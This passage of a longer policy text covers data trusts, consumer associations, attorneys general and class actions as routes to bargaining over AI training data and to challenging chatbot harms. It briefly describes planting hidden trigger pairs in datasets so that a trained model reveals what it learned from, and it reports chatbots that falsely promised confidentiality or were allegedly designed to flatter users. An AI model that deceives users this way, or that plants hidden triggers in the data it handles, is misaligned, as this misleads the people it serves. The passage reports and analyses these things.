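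The members of a data cooperative own it and usually have one vote each. If they all voted on the offer, a majority of 5,001 could accept it. More often, they elect a board to decide.

A data union is a bargaining agent that negotiates a price for its members' data and may leave each member free to accept or refuse. It doesn't need to hold the data. It has none of a trade union's legal powers, so the developer has no duty to bargain with it, and a majority vote doesn't bind anyone who hasn't joined.

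A commercial data broker might buy the sleep records for £2 each, sell them together for £100,000 and keep the £80,000 difference. It must honour its contract with the people who supplied the records and comply with data protection law, but it owes its loyalty to its shareholders.

Real projects mix these forms. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who were running such projects or working on related topics. Many projects did some of what a data trust is supposed to do, but doing all of it, with independent trustees, fiduciary duties and collective negotiation, remained difficult.

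### Fifteen choirs and one licence

Serpentine, a public gallery in London, tried to set up a data trust for recordings of people singing. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook designed for training AI models and recorded 15 community choirs across the UK singing it. The Art Newspaper (2024) described the plan beforehand as a test of a "data trust" that would look after the recordings, and of a new role called the "data trustee". The French music institute IRCAM and engineers at Stability AI, a developer of image and audio models, worked with the artists to train models for an exhibition that autumn.

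At each session, eight soloists stood in the middle with their own microphones, and the rest of the choir sang around them. The sessions produced 483 recordings, about 240 gigabytes in total, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card*.

Jennifer Ding, an independent data steward, explained the training process to the singers over Zoom and then surveyed them on what they wanted. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 100 responses. Only 4 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single box marked "I consent to AI training" would not have recorded that difference. Over 92 per cent wanted credit for their choir, and 34 per cent wanted to be credited individually.

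The team also used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to vote on and groups those who vote alike. Two of the three groups it found were wary of public sharing and commercial use. Around 80 per cent of voters were interested in sharing the recordings for non-commercial use if the choirs were credited and anything made from the recordings was shared on the same terms. Only 37 people voted, so 80 per cent is about 30 of the hundreds of singers in the project.

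Lawyers then turned these preferences into contracts, with a Serpentine company as the intermediary. Choristers sign an agreement that pools their performers' rights and sets terms on use, security, credit and payment. Soloists, whose voices can identify them, can also authorise the company to exercise their data protection rights. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) sensibly puts "Trust" in quotation marks, because the arrangement is a company with contracts rather than a legal trust.

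Serpentine's (2025) licence follows the poll closely. Users may train models for non-commercial art, education, research or private purposes. They must credit the source of the recordings and may not pass on the dataset or extract the soloists. If they release a model, they must let others use and adapt it on non-commercial terms. A company that wants commercial use must ask Serpentine, which can refuse or attach conditions.

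The penalty for breaking these terms is limited. A user who breaks them automatically loses the licence and must delete every copy of the recordings, but the deletion clause doesn't mention models. Any model the user has already released had to carry a Creative Commons licence, which nobody can revoke for people who follow its terms. Serpentine's licence also disclaims control over any use that the law allows without permission. That avoids the overreach Viveca Still sees in the Nordic collecting societies' licences, but if Parliament created an exception for commercial training, the choirs would lose much of their say over how their recordings are used.

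So far the main developers using the recordings are those that helped with the exhibition, and no company is publicly known to have bought a commercial licence. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* showed 21 downloads in a month in 2025, when only a compressed preview was available. The project needed a steward, two law firms and research grants to get this far. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the gallery's own account, lists participatory decision-making and legal constraints among the difficulties. The choirs' agreement on terms is an achievement, but nobody has yet tested whether a developer would pay for a licence on those terms.

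### A public trust over training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would collect the text and images on the public web, along with data that people entrust to it and the ratings that data labellers produce. Commercial developers would license this material for a percentage of their revenue. The money would go into funds that support the people whose work the models learn from. A royalty on an image generator, for example, could pay for grants to artists. The trust could also require audits and limits on access to the models.

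The government would give the trust its mandate, so no individual would have to join. This would remove the free-rider problem, but the trust would have no members. *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries* makes the same distinction about the NHS's secure research platforms, where institutions make the decisions and nobody acts for an individual patient. Chan and colleagues want a board with diverse views that reports to the legislature, and they leave the rest of its constitution for later.

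A developer that signed up would promise to use only the trust's data, and the trust would check this in three steps.

The trust would first hide pairs of inputs and answers in its data. If the finished model responds to one of these inputs with the matching answer, the developer has probably trained on the trust's copy. Earlier research had shown that changing 0.01 per cent of an image dataset could make a model produce a chosen caption. But the pairs must be hard to find, easy for a model to learn and harmless to its performance, and Chan and colleagues don't know whether any method meets all three conditions.

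In the second step, the trust checks whether the developer used other data. The developer saves its model at intervals during training and records which data it used in between. The trust repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares the results. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals, the developer secretly used its own data in 50 of them, and the trust repeats 50 at random. The trust has about a 93 per cent chance of repeating at least one interval that used the secret data, with a twentieth of the original computation. However, a developer might forge records that survive the comparison, and no version of the method came with a formal guarantee against this.

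Finally, the trust has to know that the model on sale is the one it checked. A cloud company could compare the digital fingerprints of the two models and refuse to run one that didn't match. If the developer owns its data centre, the trust can send both models the same unusual questions and compare how they respond. If the developer won't give anyone else its final model, the trust can do little.

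Even perfect checks only catch a developer that has signed up. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping is infeasible, because archives and researchers scrape too. So a developer that cares only about money will join if

r × R < s + p × D + b

where r is the royalty rate, R is its revenue, s is what it would spend collecting data itself, p is the chance that a court makes it pay for doing so, D is the damages, and b is the value of any other benefits of joining. Take a developer with revenue of $10 billion and a royalty of 2 per cent, or $200 million a year. Let s be $30 million and b be $10 million. A one-in-ten chance of damages as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement adds $150 million, and the developer is still $10 million better off staying out. If courts decide that scraping for training is lawful, it is $160 million better off.

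Under the proposal, the trust could attract developers by offering well-documented data and a certificate like a Fair Trade label, and the law could let it license web pages whose owners have not given permission. These measures would help small developers most, because collecting and cleaning data is a large part of their costs. Chan and colleagues accept that some regulation will probably be necessary. If the law required the trust's authorisation before commercial training, developers would have to deal with the trust. But most of the bargaining power would then come from the law, and the government could charge a levy without building a trust. The trust would add control over who gets the data and on what conditions.

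### What the projects have achieved

The public trust remains a proposal. Most of the smaller experiments have not grown, and several never got past a pilot. The Open Data Institute ran three pilots in 2018 and 2019, covering the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for data from a new district of Toronto but abandoned the whole development in 2020. The Data Trusts Initiative, a British research programme, later backed pilots involving GP records, families in Scotland and the town of Brixham. No large AI developer is publicly known to have licensed data from any of these projects.

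Drivers have a more immediate reason to pool data, because companies such as Uber set their pay and know far more than drivers do about how it is calculated. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, offered a free app that logged a driver's hours, miles and earnings across several platforms. It sold combined data to city governments, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). The Rockefeller Foundation says members could receive a share of the profits and serve on the elected board. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* reports that drivers used the analysis to choose which platform to work for.

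That is the kind of private benefit Olson thought could hold a large group together. But drivers could use the app without becoming members, so it gave them little reason to join. In March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed Driver's Seat as having ten members and being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with finding funding as one of its challenges.

Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar, relies on drivers' legal right to see their data rather than on a licence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of drivers the non-profit had supported against Uber and the rival app Ola, and ordered both companies to reveal more about automated decisions affecting the drivers. Oxford researchers later studied 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had obtained their records from Uber, and found that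 the company's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent after it changed how it calculated pay. The drivers received no payment from this, but they got evidence for a pay claim without needing Uber's permission.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected its own recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of read speech for it in ten days, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. Te Hiku considers itself the data's guardian and gives access only to organisations that respect Māori values, use the data only as the speakers agreed and pass the benefits back to Māori. It reportedly turned away an American company offering $45 an hour for recordings. At that price the whole collection would have sold for about $14,000, or less than $6 a speaker, so Te Hiku gave up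 little money to keep control.

Payments elsewhere have been small too. In a 2014 trial, Datacoup, a New York start-up that acted as a broker, offered people $8 a month for access to their social media accounts and card transactions. It has since closed. The projects described here that helped people most gave them information or a useful tool, and cash was secondary.

### Europe's rules for data intermediaries

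The European Union's Data Governance Act (DGA), which has applied since September 2023, regulates intermediaries that connect people or companies holding data with those who want to use it. The EU wanted to make these intermediaries more trustworthy so that more people would use them. The Data Trusts Initiative's *Response to DGA consultation* (2021) presented trusts to EU officials as a way for people to influence the terms on which others use their data.

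Under the EU's Data Governance Act, a data intermediation service must notify a national authority before it starts. It must operate through a separate legal entity, and it can't use the data for its own purposes or offer customers a better price if they buy its other products. A service that acts for individuals must act in their best interests, which is close to a trustee's duty of loyalty. The Act recognises data cooperatives, but it excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content, so it wouldn't cover novelists or photographers who pool their work.

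Take-up has been slow. In the first two years, at most a few dozen services registered across 27 countries. Intermediaries with hardly any income had to pay for a separate company and for compliance, and few people recognised the label they got in return.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Act and moving a lighter version of it into another law, the Data Act. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would make registration voluntary and would require intermediaries to keep their intermediation services functionally separate from their other business, instead of requiring a separate legal entity. The existing rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states adopt a replacement.

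The change would lower the cost of starting a cooperative, which has been an obstacle. It would also make it easier for a company that profits from data to run an intermediary as a sideline. Members would then have to trust an internal barrier between the intermediary and the rest of the company, which they can't inspect.

### When other people's data describes you

Even with good rules and willing buyers, data trusts would face another problem, because data about one person often reveals facts about others. Chan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who has argued that data is relational in this way. They give the example of someone whose genetic data shows which diseases her relatives may have. Her relatives never agreed to reveal this, and they couldn't have prevented it by joining a data trust.

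When one person's data reveals information about others, it lowers the price of their data as well as their privacy. *Too Much Data* (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, shows how. In a simplified example, suppose each of two sisters would want $10 to let a company learn everything about her health risks, and each sister's data reveals 80 per cent of what there is to know about the other. Once one has sold, only a fifth of the other's information is still private, so she will sell it for $2. If each expects the other to sell, both accept $2, and the company pays $4 in total for information they would have wanted $20 to give up.

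A trust that represented both sisters could hold out for the full $20. But if a third sister with equally revealing data stays outside the trust and sells, the trust has only $4 worth of private information left to protect. The company can buy from her first and then make the trust a low offer.

A company can also use strangers' data to draw conclusions about a trust's members. Suppose a lender wants to estimate how often people of a certain age and income miss payments, and the true rate is 4 per cent. Records on a million such people would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points. If 900,000 of them join a trust and refuse to share their data, the lender still has 100,000 records, and the standard error rises to only about 0.06 percentage points. The lender can still judge the members by how similar people behave. This assumes that the outsiders resemble the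 members, which may be wrong if careful people are more likely to join.

Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2018 that a DNA database covering about 2 per cent of Americans of European descent could link nearly everyone in that group to a third cousin or closer relative. Identifying a person from a cousin match still takes further research. Even so, a data trust that persuaded the other 98 per cent to keep their DNA private couldn't guarantee their anonymity.

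Delacroix and Lawrence list data of "shared provenance", which concerns more than one person, among the problems their trusts would have to solve. American labour law solves a similar problem by letting a majority of workers bind the whole workplace, so that nobody can undercut the agreed wage. A legislature could give a data trust the same power, but that would stop people outside the trust from sharing facts about themselves. Restricting how the data is used may be easier. A 2008 US law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums, which protects a woman whether or not her sister has sold her own DNA data.

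### Data that nobody else has

Defenders of data trusts reply that undercutting works only when outsiders have something similar to sell. Matt Prewitt makes a similar case for building intermediaries around unusual data such as detailed medical records, and some evidence supports it. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in the genetic testing company 23andMe and got exclusive rights to look for new drugs in its database. That was $60 for each of 23andMe's approximately 5 million customers. This overstates the price of the data, because GSK also received shares, but it is far more than anyone pays for a browsing history. 23andMe negotiated for itself, and its customers received none of the money.

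Music Business Worldwide reported in July 2026 that GEMA had sold its licensed sound files to Klangio. The sale also supports the defenders' case, but GEMA is a large, established society, and a new trust would have to find its own buyers.

Data that was once scarce can also become available elsewhere. Te Hiku had spent years recording and guarding Māori speech when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. OpenAI listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the web in the training data, more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in 2018. Some of it was probably mislabelled, and scraped audio is a poor substitute for carefully read sentences, but OpenAI didn't need Te Hiku's consent to build a first version. Trusts are in a stronger position when a buyer needs new data every year. A company that reads hospital scans, for instance, has to keep up with new scanners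 and treatments, so it would lose scans it needs next year if patients left the trust.

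## Consumer associations

A data trust has to persuade people to join before it can bargain for them. A consumer association can skip that step if the law gives it standing, the right to bring a case to court. Normally only the person who suffered a wrong can sue over it, but a statute can let an association sue in its own name on behalf of people who never joined it.

EU member states can pass laws that give consumer associations a mandate to enforce data protection law without instructions from users. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *Meta Platforms Ireland v vzbv* (2022), a case about free games on Facebook. The association also doesn't have to identify a particular person whose rights the company infringed.

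### How a European representative action works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to allow such lawsuits. It has applied since June 2023, though the European Commission acknowledges that some countries missed the deadline for putting it into national law. A lawsuit must concern a breach of an EU law listed in the directive's annex. The list includes the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act but not copyright law, so authors can't use the directive to claim payment for AI training on their work.

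An association that wants to sue in another member state first needs its own government's approval as a "qualified entity". It must be a solvent non-profit that has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year. It must also be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the lawsuit and publish its funding sources. Governments can set their own criteria for domestic cases. They must check at least every five years that approved associations still qualify, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) explains. Where national law lets outside investors fund a claim for compensation, those investors may not steer the case or use it against a competitor.

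Suppose a chatbot company charges 2 million customers €20 each for a "private" plan and keeps their chats anyway. A consumer association can seek an injunction without any customer asking for its help, including a provisional one if the matter is urgent. In some countries, it must first ask the company to stop, then wait up to two weeks. To get the injunction, the association has to show that the company broke the law, but not that any customer lost money or that the company acted deliberately or carelessly.

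The association can also seek redress, such as a refund or compensation. If it wins, the customers are entitled to their money without suing separately. A court must check any settlement. The losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs, so a failed case can be expensive for the association, though not normally for the customers. The European Union tells governments to make sure costs don't prevent associations from suing, and suggests public funding as one way.

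### Germany's register and the Dutch opt-out

Each country decides whether customers have to opt in to a claim for redress. Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Sweden require it. The Netherlands and Portugal include residents unless they opt out, and Belgium lets the court choose. People who live outside the country where the case takes place always have to opt in.

The choice between opt-in and opt-out can matter more than the strength of the case. If 2 per cent of the chatbot's customers opt in, the company faces a claim for €800,000. If the law includes all customers by default and 1 per cent opt out, the claim is for €39.6 million.

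Low participation is a problem when claims are small. In 2007 the British association Which? sued JJB Sports over price-fixed football shirts, and only about 130 people joined, although the company had sold hundreds of thousands of shirts. More than 400,000 German car owners signed up for a case against Volkswagen over diesel emissions, and those who qualified for the 2020 settlement got between about €1,350 and €6,250 each. Most claims over AI training are probably closer in size to the football shirt claims. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 as compensation for a Facebook user who had lost control of her data in a leak.

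Germany introduced its redress action in October 2023. An association must show that at least 50 consumers may have a claim, and it may get no more than 5 per cent of its funds from companies. Consumers can sign up free of charge in a public register until three weeks after the court hearing ends, so they can see how the case is going before they decide. If the association wins a collective sum, an administrator checks each claim and pays it. An outside funder may take no more than 10 per cent of the award.

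Dutch law, which changed in January 2020, is more open to new organisations. A foundation can bring a claim even if its founders created it for that case, provided it represents enough of the people affected, has proper supervision and can pay for the lawsuit. Other organisations have three months to file competing claims, and the judge picks one organisation to lead. Dutch residents then have at least a month to opt out.

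The German rules favour established associations but tend to produce smaller claims. A Dutch foundation can threaten a company with a much larger claim, although it often needs a litigation funder to pay for the case.

Dutch organisations have also won quick orders without claiming money. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Facebook and Instagram users keep a feed that doesn't profile them, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court barred xAI's Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent, in a case brought by Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse. Both orders carried penalties of €100,000 a day.

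### The attempt to stop Meta's training

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. It planned to start on 27 May. The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and on 12 May asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for a provisional ban, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

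The consumer centre, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, argued that the training had no legal basis under the GDPR. Meta was relying on its "legitimate interests", a ground that allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a lawful aim, it needs the data to achieve that aim, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. According to the judgment, which the centre has published, the centre argued that Meta hadn't shown the training to be necessary and proportionate.

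The court rejected the application on 23 May. It accepted that building AI was a legitimate aim and that Meta had no equally effective alternative to using the posts. In weighing the users' interests, it gave Meta credit for using only public posts, removing details such as names and phone numbers, and letting users object. Users could keep their posts out of training by filling in a form or making the posts private.

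The consumer centre's second argument was that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set violated the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. Wojtas and Mecklenburg report in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA* that the court disagreed. It reasoned that a platform combines data only if it links information about the same person, and Meta was not matching anyone's Facebook posts with their Instagram posts.

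Lawyers disagree about whether the decision was sound. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which advises large companies, called the dismissal convincing. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) considered the reasoning fundamentally flawed. Pesch objected that the judges treated informal statements from a Meta manager as sworn evidence. They also gave weight to a one-page press release that the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had issued the night before the hearing. In it, the regulator said that Meta could go ahead with certain safeguards, but it cited no provision of the GDPR.

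Pesch's account of the hearing depends on two people who attended, one of them on the consumer centre's side. But the criticism of the press release doesn't depend on them and seems fair. The judges ruled eleven days after the application, and urgent proceedings allow only a quick review of the evidence. Facultas, an Austrian legal publisher, also stresses that the court made only a preliminary assessment, which a full trial could change.

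Hamburg's data protection commissioner had planned to bar Meta for at least three months from training on Germans' data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He dropped the plan after the ruling, citing the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training on 27 May as planned. The Irish regulator had asked it to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

SOMI, a Dutch foundation that campaigns on data protection, also sought a ban on the training, applying to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025. The court dismissed the application on 12 August because the matter wasn't urgent enough, without ruling on whether the training was lawful.

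An association has very little time to stop a training run with an urgent application. Meta left only 43 days between its announcement and the start of training. The consumer centre went to court before anyone could examine what Meta did with the posts, and SOMI went after training had begun. A full trial would allow more evidence, but Meta would have trained the model before it ended.

### noyb's complaints

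noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, achieved more by complaining to regulators a year earlier. In June 2024 it filed complaints in 11 EU countries against Meta's original training plan. The Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta delayed the training by almost a year. During the delay it developed the right to object and the measures to remove identifying details, as Freshfields describes. noyb can't take all the credit, because Meta had been discussing its plans with the Irish regulator since March 2024. Even so, users gained a delay and some safeguards before the consumer centre went to court. The court then cited those safeguards when it ruled against the consumer centre.

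In May 2025 noyb sent Meta a warning letter and said it was considering a European class action. Austria and Ireland had approved noyb as a qualified entity the previous year. noyb calculated that Meta would owe €200 billion if each of its roughly 400 million European users could claim €500. That assumes every user takes part and a court awards each of them €500, five times what the German court suggested for the Facebook leak. If 1 per cent of users opted in for €100 each, the claim would be worth €400 million.

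noyb has also complained about what chatbots say. In March 2025 it supported a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The complaint relied on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, and asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to fix the model and to fine it. A complaint costs far less than a lawsuit, but the regulator controls how quickly the case moves and what it asks the company to do.

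### Tests and complaints in the United States

American consumer associations rarely have the standing to sue that European ones do. In federal court, an association generally has to show that the company harmed the association itself or one of its members. California used to let almost anyone sue over unfair business practices, but in 2004 voters limited this to people who had lost money or property. The District of Columbia still allows non-profit groups to sue over deceptive practices on behalf of the public.

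Associations in the United States therefore focus more on gathering evidence and asking officials to act on it. In June 2025, 22 organisations signed a complaint about chatbots that pose as therapists. The Consumer Federation of America, which represents nearly 250 consumer groups, then worked with the US PIRG Education Fund to test Character.AI. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters the two groups tested told a researcher that the conversation was confidential.

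The Federal Trade Commission, the main national consumer regulator, doesn't have to act on a complaint. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to hand over information about their companion chatbots, but the order didn't require any of them to change a chatbot. Other officials can still use consumer groups' tests. When attorneys general intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026, their filing quoted one of the privacy promises the chatbot made during the consumer groups' test.

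### Attorneys general as representatives

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, whom voters elect in most states. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the attorney general can enforce it in the state's name. Residents don't have to join the case and can't opt out of it. Unlike an association, the attorney general can usually demand documents before suing. She can ask for an injunction and civil penalties without proving what each resident lost. Penalties normally go to the state, though she may also seek compensation for residents.

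Arizona allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer fraud law. If a court counted 300,000 users as 300,000 violations, the maximum would be $3 billion. Judges usually impose far less than the maximum and may count violations differently, but a company has to consider the risk when deciding whether to settle.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in state courts. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on developing self-improving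 models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI says it already has parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided any of these cases.

Because the states sued separately, OpenAI must persuade eight more judges, and a victory in Iowa wouldn't end the case in Montana. The states can also point to a recent success, Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Attorneys general can share the work and reuse what they learned from the last case, which makes them look more like Galanter's repeat players than the overstretched officials he described. But the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and all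 but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

An attorney general can also negotiate before suing. California's Rob Bonta met OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2025 after a family alleged that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the talks and thought the company was working urgently on changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). California was not one of the nine states that had sued by October 2026. Private talks can produce changes sooner than a trial, but residents can't easily tell what the attorney general asked for or gave up.

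### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A bankruptcy court tries to raise money for a company's creditors, and most chatbot users aren't creditors. Two days after Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale and set nine conditions for a buyer of the platform and its data.

At first, the attorneys general did not get what they asked for. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule their objections to the auction rules. Character.ai then filed a 48-page draft contract for buyers that contained none of the nine user data conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The draft also specified that investigations by attorneys general wouldn't count as a serious problem with the business.

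They had more success in getting an independent expert to examine the sale. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office had also asked for this expert, a consumer privacy ombudsman who advises the court on the sale of personal data. The office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether it could sell chats (Smalley 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The court ordered the appointment. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's justice department, Nguyen (2026) credits the states for urging the appointment.

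On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge let the bid go forward only if the backer was named. The backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

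By then the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it formally objected to the proposed sale. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The coalition also asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the coalition cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made the diet company WW and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

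Smirks and Pangs won the auction at more than three times its opening bid. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' chats will transfer with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, but under-18s' chats will not. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

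The attorneys general can reasonably claim some credit for the exclusion of under-18s' data from the sale, since they had pressed to protect children from the start. The exclusion covers only about a tenth of the American accounts and may miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. The sale also includes the AI models, along with anything they have learned from children's chats. For adults, the outcome depends on what conditions, if any, the judge adds.

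The Consumer Federation of America had much less influence on the sale than the attorneys general. In November, it sent the judge a four-page letter warning about data brokers and advertising companies. No lawyer signed the letter, and the federation didn't ask for any particular order.

### Small budgets and chosen harms

A consumer association can ask a court to change a company's conduct without adding up millions of small losses. This suits complaints about AI, because it is hard to put a price on a misleading promise of privacy or on a post that Meta uses for training. It also avoids part of the free-rider problem, since the association can sue even if nobody contributes to the case, though somebody still has to pay for the association itself.

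noyb set out to raise €250,000 for its first year, 2018. It has grown since, but Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, which is more than noyb's original target every minute. The consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia is much larger and gets most of its money from public sources, but it also runs about 60 local advice offices, where people bring problems with energy bills and phone contracts. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, takes in over $200 million a year, mainly because people pay for its ratings. That is one of Olson's selective benefits, and it pays for testing and campaigning that help people who don't subscribe.

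German law makes it a little cheaper for a consumer association to lose a redress action. Courts calculate legal fees from the amount in dispute, but they cap that amount at €300,000 for redress actions. The cap doesn't limit the cost of finding out how an AI model works, which may require outside experts.

With so little money, an association has to choose its cases carefully. The therapist characters made a good target because anyone could test them and the false promise of confidentiality was easy to understand. An association would find it much harder to investigate whether a chatbot gives slightly worse financial advice to people who write poor English, even if that harmed more people. The investigation would need thousands of test conversations and a statistician, and the result might not interest a regulator.

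The people a consumer association represents may also disagree with its decision to sue. Meta argued that training on European posts would help its AI understand European languages and cultures, and some users presumably wanted that. If the consumer centre had won in Cologne, the ban would have applied to their posts too. They had no vote on whether to bring the case, and they could not have opted out of the ban, whereas users who disliked the training could opt out of it by filling in a form.

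## Class actions

American consumer associations can rarely sue on behalf of strangers, but a person with her own claim can ask a court to let her do so in a class action. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts.

### From a few plaintiffs to a class

A class action begins with a few named plaintiffs, who define the class in their complaint. They represent only themselves until a judge certifies the class. The judge must find that the class is too large for everyone to join the case individually, and that its members share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and they must be able to protect the other members' interests. In a claim for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than other ways of resolving the dispute.

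Many complaints about AI would fail as class actions because individual questions outweigh the shared ones. If a chatbot gave a million people bad tax advice, the court would need to know what each person asked, whether they followed the answer and how much they lost as a result. Claims over copying a pirate library raise far fewer individual questions, and the Copyright Act's fixed range of damages lets a court award money without measuring each author's loss.

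Group lawsuits may also work better against automated decisions than against human ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination, partly because thousands of managers had made the decisions separately. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his case against Workday, whose software many employers use for recruitment. The judge reasoned that they were all challenging the same system. Mobley's case uses a procedure for age discrimination claims that is separate from class actions and requires people to opt in.

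A judge who certifies a class also appoints class counsel, the lawyers who will run the case. In a damages case, class members then receive notice by the best practicable means, and anyone who wants to keep their own claim can opt out by a deadline. The result binds everyone else in the class, including people who never read the notice.

Most certified cases that get that far end in a settlement. Members can object at a hearing, and the judge can approve the deal only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", but can't rewrite it. Members give up the claims listed in a release, and an administrator collects their claim forms and pays them.

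### How certification raises the stakes

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. If each had one eligible book, the most they could have won in statutory damages was $450,000, which Anthropic could easily have paid. Class certification eventually brought 482,460 works into the case, which raised the maximum to $72.4 billion without strengthening the evidence that Anthropic had broken the law.

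Suppose a company has a 95 per cent chance of paying nothing at trial and a 5 per cent chance of paying $10 billion, which would bankrupt it. Its expected loss is $500 million, but it will pay more than that to avoid the trial. Anthropic told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that it faced potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The federal judge Richard Posner objected to this pressure to settle in *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), which concerned haemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials. Posner refused to let a single jury decide thousands of claims, because the manufacturers might settle a weak case to avoid bankruptcy. But in a 2004 case about small loans, he recognised that without a class action there would be no lawsuits, since hardly anyone sues over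 $30.

Both arguments have some merit in Anthropic's case. The company had a plausible defence and a strong reason not to argue it before a jury. But if the court had not certified the class, Anthropic would probably have paid most authors nothing.

The authors also risked losing class certification. Rule 23 lets a company ask an appeals court to review certification immediately, and Anthropic's request was pending when the two sides settled. If the Ninth Circuit had reversed the certification, Anthropic would have faced only the named plaintiffs' claims.

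### Why users can't join and authors can

Many companies require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. OpenAI's terms for American users have included this requirement and a ban on class actions, although new users could opt out within 30 days. Few people read a chatbot's terms closely enough to find that option.

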